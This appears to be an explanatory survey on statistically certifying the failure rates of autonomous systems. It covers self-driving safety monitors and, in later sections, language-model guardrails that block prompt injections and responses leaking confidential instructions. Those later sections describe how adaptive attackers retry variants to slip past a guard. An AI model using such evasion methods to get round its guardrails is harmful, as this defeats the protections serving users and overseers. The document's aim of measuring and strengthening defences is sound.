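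Testers can reduce the number of runs by testing no more than two faults at once. This covers 51 combinations and takes 15,249 runs under the first plan, but leaves out the 192 combinations with three or more faults. Testers then need a reason to believe that a third fault won't cause a new kind of failure. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of faults grows. Ten faults at three levels have 59,049 combinations and would need 17.7 million runs.

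### Why a search finds failures but gives no rate

Testers can use an algorithm to search for failures instead of sampling scenarios. It runs a scenario, measures how close the system came to an accident, and adjusts the next scenario to bring the system closer to one. If the search produces 50 crashes in 1,000 simulated drives, that doesn't imply a 5% failure rate, because the algorithm chose the drives for being dangerous. Finding no crashes doesn't give a bound on the failure rate either. The zero-failure rule requires independent draws from the conditions of use, and the search may have spent all its runs on scenarios far from the ones that cause crashes.

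Searching can find failures that random sampling would almost never reach. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a wrong label's score depends equally on all of them, and noise can change each by up to a fixed amount. Random changes mostly cancel out, but an attacker who chooses the direction of every change can shift the score by 96 times the standard deviation that random noise produces. RoMA's claims therefore cover only natural disturbances, not attacks.

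Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, searched for dangerous combinations of driving scenarios and network outputs. The scenario matters because a wrong output isn't always hazardous. For example, if a car mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian and stops, nobody is harmed. His method divides the problem into smaller parts and searches them together. In a self-driving case study, it was more effective and efficient than a standard genetic algorithm. He warns that testers can't assume a whole region is safe just because some points in it are.

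### Combining search and sampling

Importance sampling lets testers concentrate on dangerous conditions and still estimate how often failures would occur in normal use. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses it to derive a bound that holds for a finite number of runs.

They first use a statistical model to learn roughly where a system fails. They then draw a share $\alpha$ of the test runs from that region and the rest from the normal conditions of use. Finally, they give each run a weight to undo the oversampling:

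$$w(\theta)=\frac{\mu_n(\theta)}{\alpha\,\mu_s(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_n(\theta)} .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the starting conditions of a run, $\mu_n$ is their distribution in normal use, and $\mu_s$ is the distribution that targets the suspected failure region. Each failure counts as $w$ instead of 1, and each success as 0. The average of these values, $\bar Z$, estimates the failure rate in normal use. Because the mixture includes some ordinary runs, no weight exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$, which limits how much a single unexpected failure can distort the result.

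The Clopper–Pearson bound no longer applies because the outcomes aren't simple passes and fails. Dietrich and colleagues use an empirical Bernstein bound, which takes the variance $\hat V$ of the weighted outcomes into account. With confidence $1-\beta$, the failure rate is at most

$$\bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

In a test on a simulated cruise-control system, the gap between this bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ for the binomial bound. Quadrupling the number of runs cut this bound's gap to about a quarter and the binomial bound's gap to about half.

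A simple case shows when this helps. Suppose a car always crashes in one small region of conditions and never outside it, and one drive in 1,000 enters that region. The testers have located the region exactly and draw half their runs from it. About half of all runs end in a crash, but each crash has a weight of about 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 0.1%, which is correct. The next table compares the 95% upper bounds, assuming the number of crashes equals its expected value.

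| Runs | Ordinary sampling, binomial bound | Importance sampling, Bernstein bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.170% | 0.275% |
| 100,000 | 0.118% | 0.118% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.105% | 0.102% |

With 10,000 runs, importance sampling gives the worse bound, even though the testers know exactly where the failures are. Nearly all the difference comes from the last term of the formula, which allows for failures outside the suspected region. Only the ordinary half of the runs can provide evidence about those failures. A better formula could reduce this term but not remove it, because even if none of the ordinary runs reveals a new kind of failure, the zero-failure rule can only bound the rate of such failures at about $6/N$. Importance sampling is therefore good at measuring a known danger, but testers would still need billions of runs to rule out unknown dangers at a rate of one in a billion.

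### From the simulator to the world

Every bound from simulated runs applies directly only to the simulator. According to *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by DNV, which worked on the same method, the result can be applied to a real system only if the simulator reflects reality well enough and the assumed mix of operating conditions is appropriate.

In the cruise-control test, Dietrich and colleagues started with distances and speeds that were safe if a car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then tested them with braking at only 3. With this one change, some starting conditions that had been safe led to collisions. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 56 metres to stop at the first rate and 150 metres at the second.

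The effect on the bound is easy to write down. A real failure either also occurs in a simulation of the same situation or it doesn't, so

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{real failure, simulated success}).$$

More simulated runs reduce uncertainty only about the simulated failure rate. If testers show that this rate is below 0.01%, but the simulator could miss failures in 0.5% of situations, the upper bound on the real system's failure rate is 0.51%.

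Measuring the second term requires real trials. Suppose engineers reproduce 299 randomly chosen real drives in the simulator and find no real failure that the simulator missed. They can say with 95% confidence that such failures occur in less than 1% of drives, so the bound on real failures is 1% plus the simulated rate. But if none of the 299 real drives ended in a failure, those drives alone show with the same confidence that the real failure rate is below 1%, and the simulation adds nothing to the statistical claim.

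Engineers who claim a lower failure rate than the real trials support need other reasons to trust the simulator, such as well-tested physics or measurements of how the sensors behave. GS and colleagues add noise to an existing simulator to represent the real world, and they say their method still needs testing in a real deployment. Until then, a 1% bound on the walker's failures in undisturbed episodes applies only to a simulated robot.

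## Safety monitors in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars can supply a large number of decisions made on real roads, which simulated robots can't. In some designs, one channel, usually built from neural networks, proposes a path or a speed, and a second channel, the safety monitor, checks each proposal. The monitor either allows the proposal or intervenes, for example by switching to a simple fallback that stops the car. Because each of the monitor's decisions is a yes or a no, engineers can count its errors as in any pass-or-fail test, but they first have to find out which decisions were wrong.

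### How engineers judge each decision

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) treats each run of the monitor as one trial. The log records the monitor's decision, the data it used, the software version and the driving conditions. Before looking at the results, engineers write down the rule that the monitor should intervene if continuing with the proposed plan would break a stated safety condition. A false alarm is an intervention against a safe plan, and a miss is a failure to intervene against an unsafe one.

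If the monitor allows a plan and nothing intervenes later, the recordings show what happened next. In a large US field trial of connected cars, researchers recorded video and took sensor readings ten times a second, and analysts later classified the warnings as valid, false or missed.

A safety monitor's intervention is hard to judge because it changes what happens next. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer can depend on how they model other people. The braking looks like a false alarm if they assume the driver ahead would have sped up, but correct if they assume that driver would have braked.

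Salako and Muhammad give a made-up log to show how this works. A car is travelling at 14.8 metres per second and closing on an object 22.4 metres ahead at 7.3 metres per second, so it would reach the object in about three seconds. The monitor intervenes, but a reconstruction shows that the plan was safe, so the intervention was a false alarm. Two decisions later, with the object 20.9 metres away, the monitor allows a plan that later recordings show to be unsafe.

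In Salako and Muhammad's main example, the log contains 50,000 decisions from one set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 metres per second. The monitor made two false alarms and two misses. They don't calculate a bound for this log, but the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% upper limit of 0.018% for all errors and 0.013% for misses. With so few errors, a handful of wrong labels would change these limits a lot, and Salako and Muhammad assume in their statistics that every label is right.

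The limits are also rates per decision, and most decisions are easy. If only 100 of the 50,000 plans were dangerous, a monitor that allowed every plan would have been 99.8% accurate. The tested monitor would have missed 2% of the dangerous plans, with an upper limit of 6.2%.

### The mileage argument and the fleets of 2026

Most public arguments about self-driving cars concern the whole vehicle. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, the zero-failure rule requires

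$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need 12.5 years. Other claims require more driving.

| What the developer wants to show, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
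| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

In the last row, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety by test-driving alone before selling cars. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

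By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Google's successor in this field, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. The company reported 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction implies about three crashes with a serious injury or death instead of 58. Assuming a constant rate, the 95% upper confidence limit for these crashes is 2.9 per 100 million miles, compared with a rate of about 21 for human drivers.

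That is strong evidence about serious crashes in those cities, because the difference is so large. The evidence about deaths alone is weaker. Even if none of the three crashes was fatal, 271.3 million miles is just short of the 275 million required, and one death would raise the requirement to 435 million. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark also covers all US roads, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and includes almost no snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are similarly cautious because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The miles also come from many versions of the software rather than one frozen model.

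A low crash rate can also hide a specific fault. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Waymo had already recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query…* (2026) reports that the regulator found most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so this fault would not have appeared in the crash figures.

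In a 2025 mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Phil Koopman called the RAND calculation dated. He argued that overall failure rates leave out many safety issues, such as negligent driving and shifting risk from one group of people to another.

The crash figures are also weak evidence of how well the monitor works. A car whose planning channel rarely produces dangerous plans can have an excellent record even if its monitor would miss half of them. Engineers need evidence from the monitor's own decisions, and they would like to combine it with what they knew before the car went on the road.

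### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate is before testing, and updates it with the test results. In their calculation for flight software, for example, Littlewood and Strigini treated every failure rate as equally plausible before testing. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior like that. Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that assessors may unintentionally misuse common Bayesian methods.

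In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors fit those beliefs, so the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test and reports that confidence.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a monitor errs on at most one decision in 10,000, and has no other firm belief. The safety case needs 95% confidence that it errs on at most one in 1,000. The monitor then makes $n$ independent decisions without an error. To find the most sceptical prior:

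1. The 90% must lie at or below one in 10,000. A sceptic puts all of it exactly there, because a monitor that good but no better is the least likely to produce a clean record.
2. The other 10% can lie anywhere above that. A sceptic puts it just above one in 1,000, where the monitor breaks the claim but still has the best possible chance of a clean record.

Bayes' rule then gives

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{0.9\,(0.9999)^n}{0.9\,(0.9999)^n+0.1\,(0.999)^n}.$$

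The Bayesian calculation reaches 95% after 830 decisions, while the zero-failure rule requires 2,995. The Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this particular monitor, unlike the 95% in the zero-failure rule.

The saving comes entirely from the assessor's initial confidence.

| Initial confidence that the monitor errs at most once in 10,000 decisions | Error-free decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
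| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out undecided needs slightly more evidence than the zero-failure rule requires, and one who is already 95% confident needs no test at all. The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the assessor leaves unstated, but it does not correct for a stated belief that is too optimistic. Assessors can base that belief on earlier tests, the record of similar systems or structured interviews with experts, and they can repeat the calculation with lower values to see how much the result changes.

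In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied a version of the method to whole cars. They found that prior knowledge could help substantially if a car's design justified strong expectations of safety before road testing. By the formula above, an assessor already 90% confident that a car's death rate was at most a tenth of the human rate would need 76 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million.

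### When the records don't say what kind of error occurred

A company may log that a monitor made four errors without recording which were false alarms and which were misses. Salako and Muhammad show that counting all four as failures and applying conservative Bayesian inference to the total can give far too much confidence, even though this seems cautious.

Their model has three possible outcomes for each decision: a correct answer, a false alarm with probability $P$, or a miss with probability $Q$. The claim is that $P+Q$ is at most $b$. The assessor is confident to degree $a$ that the monitor meets a stricter target, and also accepts that no monitor is perfect, so the error rate has a floor. In all four of their theorems, the lowest justifiable confidence has the form

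$$\frac{a\,L_{\text{good}}}{a\,L_{\text{good}}+(1-a)\,L_{\text{bad}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{good}}$ is the lowest probability of the observed record among monitors that meet the target, and $L_{\text{bad}}$ is the highest among monitors that violate the claim. The theorems differ in what the records contain and where the assessor sets the floor.

| Theorem | Records show | Assessor sets a minimum for | Effect of a single error |
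|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of errors | The total error rate | Confidence falls but can recover |
| 2 | Number of errors | Each type separately | Confidence falls but can recover |
| 3 | Number of each type | The total error rate | Confidence falls to zero permanently |
| 4 | Number of each type | Each type separately | Confidence falls and may take much longer to recover |

If the monitor makes no errors, all four theorems give the same answer. The result for Theorem 3 follows from the assessor's beliefs, although it looks strange. With a floor only on the total error rate, every good monitor might raise false alarms but never miss. If so, a single miss proves that the monitor isn't good, and no number of later correct decisions can change this. The assessor can avoid this problem with evidence that even the best monitors sometimes make each type of error, which Theorem 4 requires.

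The log of 50,000 decisions shows how much the error types can matter. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's error rate is at most one in 10,000, and believes that no monitor can have a rate below one in 100,000 for either type of error. The claim is that the monitor's error rate is at most three in 10,000. Theorem 2 gives the first row of this table, and Theorem 4 gives the others.

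| Record of 50,000 decisions | Lowest justifiable confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Four errors, types ignored | 99.5% |
| Two false alarms and two misses | 99.5% |
| One false alarm and three misses | 95.4% |
| Four misses | 22% |

In the last case, a sceptic can suppose that nearly all of a good monitor's errors are false alarms. Such a monitor would produce about 4.5 false alarms and 0.5 misses in 50,000 decisions, so a record of no false alarms and four misses would be very unlikely. A bad monitor whose errors are mostly misses would be about 32 times as likely as the good one to produce that record. An assessor who saw only "four errors" would report 99.5% confidence, when the full record might support only 22%.

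When the error types are not recorded, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every possible split of the errors and reporting the lowest. This is safe, but here it turns a comfortable pass into a clear failure, so companies have good reason to record the types.

The gap can be much wider at the low error rates that safety functions need. In one scenario, the assessor is 90% confident that a monitor errs at most once in about nine billion decisions. The monitor then makes one error after roughly 900 billion correct decisions. If the assessor ignores the error's type, about 10 billion further correct decisions restore 95% confidence. Under Theorem 4, it takes about 10 trillion. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each making ten decisions a second around the clock, would take about four days to make 10 billion decisions and more than ten years to make 10 trillion. These figures are illustrative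 and don't come from any standard.

These calculations also assume that decisions are independent, which is doubtful when a monitor runs several times a second on nearly the same scene. Salako and Muhammad tested a model in which one outcome can affect the next. Even slight doubt about independence lowered the confidence, and after a long enough run of correct decisions, further successes reduced it towards zero, because an unreliable monitor can also have a long run of correct decisions if conditions stay easy. They advise using their results only between significant changes to the software or the driving environment.

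### Estimating performance one situation at a time

One way to deal with changing conditions is to keep a separate score for each. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, do this for components such as pedestrian detectors. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and assume that the failure rate is roughly constant within each one. For every situation they count successes and failures, then estimate the success rate as

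$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{successes}+\text{failures}+2}.$$

The added 1 and 2 represent a weak prior belief in a 50% success rate. An uncertainty score, 2 divided by the same denominator, starts at 1 and shrinks as data accumulate. If the car can't determine which situation it is in, the method splits the evidence by probability. For example, if there is an 80% chance that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

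In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 trials but stayed more uncertain for the rarer situations. Herd and colleagues then tested an object detector on 10,000 labelled road images. The next table shows the share of people it found. The last column adds Clopper–Pearson bounds, treating each person as an independent trial.

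| Situation | Found | Missed | CUBICS estimate | Uncertainty score | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 | 64.8% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 | 63.8% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 | 53.8% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 | 9.4% |

The overall figure barely reflects the poor result in fog, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appear in foggy images at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues suggest that developers respond to such a result by restricting use in fog or collecting more data in those conditions. Developers can also combine the situations into one estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. For people, this gives the same 65.3% as pooling the images, but with an uncertainty score 21 times higher.

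When there are very few data, the CUBICS estimate depends mostly on its prior, an assumed success rate of 50%. The images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The raw success rate is zero, but CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty score of 0.67. Herd and colleagues prefer this to drawing a firm conclusion from one image, and it works well for deciding where to test next. The 33% could mislead in a safety claim, since it comes entirely from the assumed 50% and the lower bound is zero. CUBICS reports an expected value rather than a lower bound, so anyone using it in a certificate would have to calculate the bound separately.

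Estimates for situations with little data are also sensitive to wrong weather labels. If 1% of the people seen on clear days were mislabeled as seen in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for that kind of fog would rise from 25% to 51%. Herd and colleagues conclude from their tests that such mistakes mostly blur the differences between situations and don't cause overconfidence. By their formula, though, this mislabeling would lower the uncertainty score for fog from 0.083 to 0.030, making the less accurate estimate look more reliable.

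The road-image study divides situations by weather and time of day but not by distance, so missing a person close to the car counts the same as missing someone far away and half hidden. Adding distance would help, but every new condition multiplies the number of situations, as with the boxes in the runway network's domain. Many situations would then have little or no data. Herd and colleagues propose models that share information between related situations, which would require assumptions about how those situations are related.

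### What the car standards ask for

Four standards cover different parts of the problem, and Salako and Muhammad outline what each one asks for.

| Standard | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control of hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Developers rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and the rating determines how rigorously they must specify, verify and test the software |
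| ISO 21448 | Control of hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the function isn't good enough, such as a camera system that can't interpret an unusual scene |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument for AI components, adapting the other two ISO standards |
| UL 4600 | A structured way to examine the evidence behind safety claims for autonomous products |

Their outline doesn't mention a required confidence bound in any of the four. Before ISO/PAS 8800 was published, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that existing safety standards set numerical failure targets for whole safety functions but not for software. The usual reason is that software, unlike hardware, doesn't fail at random. Kläs and colleagues argue that a target still makes sense for learned components, because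 developers can't remove every fault but can estimate how often drivers will encounter the faults that remain.

Kläs and colleagues give the example of a network that must recognise stop signs. The target is that it misses at most 0.2% of signs without giving a warning, with 99.99% confidence. In a test on 100,000 representative images, the network passes if it misses fewer than 149. This assumes that the car never leaves the conditions the images represent, which are public streets in Germany. If 0.05% of the signs it meets are outside those conditions, for example because the car has crossed into France, Kläs and colleagues assume that the network misses all of them. The test must then show that it misses at most 0.15% of the other signs. If the share outside those conditions reached 0.2%, the network could meet the target only by never missing a German sign, which no finite test can show.

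## Language-model guardrails with a certified miss rate

For the stop-sign network, only missed signs counted against the target. A guardrail can err by letting an attack through or by blocking a harmless text, and making it stricter to catch more attacks usually means it blocks more harmless texts too. Engineers can bound the rate of missed attacks as they would the rate of missed signs, then look for the guardrail that blocks the fewest harmless texts within that limit.

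### A model that answers "block" or "allow"

Some guardrails are classifiers that developers train for the purpose. Others are general-purpose language models with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, that describes a policy and asks for a one-word answer, BLOCK or ALLOW. Two rates describe such a guard:

$$R=P(\text{allow}\mid\text{attack}),\qquad U=P(\text{allow}\mid\text{harmless text}).$$

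$R$ is the missed-attack rate and $U$ is the benign pass rate. A guard that blocks everything has an $R$ of zero, but it is unusable because its $U$ is also zero.

If a guard gives each text a score, the developer can trade one rate against the other by moving a threshold. Many hosted language models don't give usable scores, so the prompt is the main control. Prompts don't lie on a scale from strict to lenient, so the developer has to search for a good one. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) proposes two search procedures, CPS and CRISP, that put a certified limit on $R$ and then try to maximize $U$.

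### CPS: testing a fixed list of prompts

The researchers split their labelled texts at random, with 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for a final check. CPS then has four steps:

1. Draw 20 random samples from the training data and run an existing prompt-writing program on each, which gives 20 prompts.
2. Run every prompt on the attacks in the certification set and calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its missed-attack rate.
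3. Discard every prompt whose bound is above the limit.
4. From the rest, choose the prompt that allows the most harmless texts in the certification set.

If no prompt survives the third step, CPS returns nothing.

The aim is 90% confidence that every surviving prompt is within the limit. With 20 prompts, the Bonferroni correction raises the confidence needed for each bound to 99.5%. One dataset has 149 attacks for certification. Under a 10% limit, a prompt tested alone could miss nine of them and pass, but with 20 prompts, each can miss at most five, or 3.4%. A larger sample reduces this penalty. In a dataset with 903 certification attacks, each of the 20 prompts can miss up to 67, or 7.4%.

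The guarantee for harmless texts is looser. If the developer accepts a further 10% risk of error, the chosen prompt's true benign pass rate is within 12 percentage points of the best surviving prompt's on the larger dataset and within 22 points on the smaller one.

### Why reusing the certification set would void the bound

CPS can't certify a good prompt if none of the 20 is good. A developer might then look at the attacks that the prompts missed, write a better prompt and test it on the same set. This repeats the mistake of testing the pedestrian detector on scenes from its own retraining. The bound can fail even if the developer sees only summary results.

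Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with random numbers. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 features and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have an expected accuracy above 50% on new data. They kept 500 features that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier that combined those features by vote. It scored over 63% on the held-out set.

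Chance correlations on the held-out set explain the size of the error. Each selected feature had passed a minimum correlation there, and the average among them was about 0.015. Over 500 features, these correlations add up to 7.6, while the random variation in the vote has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500}$, or 22.4. The vote therefore leans towards the correct label by 0.34 standard deviations, which makes it right 63% of the time on the held-out set, but this lean disappears on new data.

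The Bonferroni correction doesn't solve this problem, because it requires the developer to fix the list of prompts before seeing any results. A developer who writes each prompt in response to earlier results could have written many others if those results had been different, and the correction would have to cover those too.

A simple remedy is to use fresh data for every test. But *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) points out that the data required then grow in proportion to the number of tests. CRISP can try up to 41 prompts. If 903 attacks were split among them, each prompt would get 22. Even a prompt that blocked all 22 would have an upper bound of 24% on its miss rate, after correction for 41 tests.

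### How CRISP limits the feedback

CRISP generates up to two new prompts in each of 20 rounds. It asks a language model to rewrite the best certified prompt so far to allow harmless texts that the prompt had wrongly blocked. It also asks the model to rewrite the most promising uncertified prompt to block attacks that the prompt had missed. All the examples shown to the model come from the training data.

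The certification attacks stay behind a procedure called Guess and Check, which Rogers and colleagues developed from the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues. For each new prompt:

1. **Guess.** Calculate an upper bound from the training attacks. If it is above the limit, reject the prompt without using the certification set.
2. **Check.** Otherwise, calculate the same kind of bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, report the training bound. The search learns only that the prompt passed the check.
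3. **Round.** If the prompt fails the check, report its missed-attack rate on the certification set, rounded to a coarse grid, plus a safety margin. Record a failure, which makes later bounds stricter.

The certification set is usually larger than the training set, so it tends to give a lower bound unless the prompt has overfitted the training examples. Most checks should therefore pass.

This works because the search can branch only when the answers differ. If the training data and the rewriting model's random choices are held fixed, a run in which every check passes can produce only one sequence of prompts, as if the developer had listed them in advance. A failed check adds branches, one for each rounded value that the procedure might report. The proof imagines the whole tree of possible prompts, drawn before anyone looks at the certification attacks, and divides the 10% risk of error among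 its branches. After $i$ checks, of which $f$ failed, the next bound may use a risk of

$$\beta=\frac{0.10\;c_i\,c_f}{\nu},\qquad c_j=\frac{6}{\pi^2(j+1)^2},$$

where $\nu$ counts the possible positions of the failures and the possible rounded values. The $c_j$ add up to 1, so the total risk never exceeds 10%.

Each check makes the next one harder to pass. The first bound can use a risk of 3.7%, but after ten checks without a failure, only 0.03% is available. This matters when data are scarce, as in the smallest prompt-injection dataset, which has 58 training attacks. With a 10% limit, even a prompt that blocks all 58 can pass the first step only four times, because at the fifth attempt its training bound would be 10.6%.

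CRISP doesn't use the harmless texts in the certification set until the last step, when it chooses among the certified prompts.

### Results on four datasets

Jawad and colleagues tested the procedures on four datasets. Two contain prompt injections, texts that try to override a model's instructions. These appear in outside documents in BIPIA and in users' messages in Deepset. The other two datasets contain model responses that reveal confidential instructions or personal information. On each prompt-injection dataset, the researchers tested two small OpenAI models as guards, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini, with three limits, for a total of 12 settings. CPS certified a prompt in eight of them and CRISP in all 12. The table shows the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless texts allowed on the final test data.

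| Guard model and dataset | Limit on missed attacks | CPS: missed / allowed | CRISP: missed / allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, BIPIA | 10% | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% |
| | 20% | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% |
| | 30% | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% |
| GPT-4o mini, Deepset | 10% | none certified | 2% / 83% |
| | 20% | 5% / 97% | 13% / 95% |
| | 30% | 16% / 96% | 11% / 96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, BIPIA | 10% | none certified | 1% / 78% |
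| | 20% | none certified | 14% / 85% |
| | 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Deepset | 10% | none certified | 4% / 94% |
| | 20% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
| | 30% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |

No certified prompt exceeded its miss-rate limit. Every search started from the same basic prompt, which missed between 29% and 60% of attacks, depending on the model and dataset. PIGuard, a classifier trained for this task, missed 15% of attacks on BIPIA and allowed 86% of harmless texts, so a certified prompt can be competitive with a specialised guard.

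CRISP is better than CPS at finding a prompt that can be certified, but it doesn't always choose the better prompt. On BIPIA with GPT-4o mini, CRISP's prompt blocked 42% of harmless texts at the strictest limit, 10%, compared with 14% at the looser limits. Much of this blocking was avoidable, since the prompt missed only 2% of attacks and CPS found one that met the same limit while blocking 16% of harmless texts.

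For the two datasets of model responses, the researchers tested only a 30% limit on the miss rate. Both procedures met it, with miss rates between 8% and 22%. On the confidential-instructions data, CRISP's prompt allowed only 60% of harmless responses.

To check the guarantee, CRISP was run on 50 random redivisions of BIPIA at each of the 20% and 30% limits, using 10 rounds and GPT-4o mini. In one of the 100 runs, it failed to certify a prompt. In the other 99, the missed-attack rate on the test data was always within the limit and averaged about half of it. The guarantee is that the rate stays within the limit with only 90% probability, so the procedure seems conservative, though the redivisions overlap and aren't independent experiments.

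The 90% confidence also applies to each run of CRISP separately, so a developer who runs it at all three limits and then picks one certificate can be only 70% confident that it is right.

The certificate also assumes independent samples and a frozen guard model. The researchers removed exact duplicates from the data, but near-copies of one attack would make the sample less independent, like frames from the same night drive. A developer who rents a model may not know when it changes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested one model and received another version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was the response's version field.

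### How far these limits are from safety-critical use

If 1,000 attacks a day reach a guard that misses 10% of them, 100 get through. This may be acceptable for a chatbot with other protections, and Jawad and colleagues recommend certified prompts as one layer among several.

Suppose a guard protects an aircraft function, one attack arrives every hour, and each missed attack causes a major failure. At the usual limit for such failures, the guard could miss only one attack in 100,000, a rate 10,000 times lower than the strictest limit in the study. To show this with 90% confidence, the developer would need about 230,000 attacks without a miss for a single prompt, or about 530,000 if the prompt were chosen from 20. BIPIA had 903 certification attacks, so even if one prompt had blocked them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would have been 0.25%.

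There can be too few realistic examples to support even a modest limit. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) set a 1% limit on harmful calls by language models to other software. But for calls involving credentials such as passwords, the lowest limit the sample could support was between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

### Attackers who adapt

A certificate for a guardrail applies to a fixed population of attacks. If the limit is 5%, at most about one attack in 20 from that population gets through. An attacker who can see whether each attempt worked doesn't draw at random from that population. He can keep trying and, unlike a heat load on a cable, use the results to look for the weakest point. Even if he learns nothing and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, he has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts.

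Jawad and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers from their guarantee, but they did run one test with repeated attempts. They prepared variants of 30 BIPIA attacks in advance and counted an attack as successful if the guard allowed any of its variants. With 40 variants per attack, about 80% of the attacks succeeded against a prompt from an ordinary optimiser. Against the CRISP prompt for the 10% limit, no more than 7% succeeded, even with 100 variants. That is encouraging, but two successes in 30 give a 95% upper bound of about 20%, and this prompt also blocked 42% of harmless texts. The variants were the same for every guard, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could do by studying this one.

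A formal proof could cover attacks that nobody has tried. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, attempted one for three classifiers that detect toxic text. Such a classifier converts each text into a list of numbers and then calculates a score from them. The researchers drew a box around the lists for 10,000 harmful texts and found the point in the box with the lowest score. If $w_i$ is the weight on the $i$th number, which ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$ in the box, that score depends on

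$$z_{\min}=\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\;w_i u_i)+b .$$

If the classifier labels this worst point as harmful, it labels every point in the box as harmful. All three classifiers failed this test, even when the researchers used several smaller boxes. However, a box around points in so many dimensions has corners far from any of them, and perhaps no real text corresponds to the worst point. The researchers can't convert the point back into text to check. The result shows that this proof fails for these classifiers, but it doesn't show that an attack exists.

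### Two guards with the same blind spots

Developers often put a second guard behind the first. As with a backup pressure sensor or a second version of flight software, the benefit depends on whether the two fail independently. If each guard misses at most 5% of attacks, at most 0.25% get past both when their errors are independent, but up to 5% can when they aren't.

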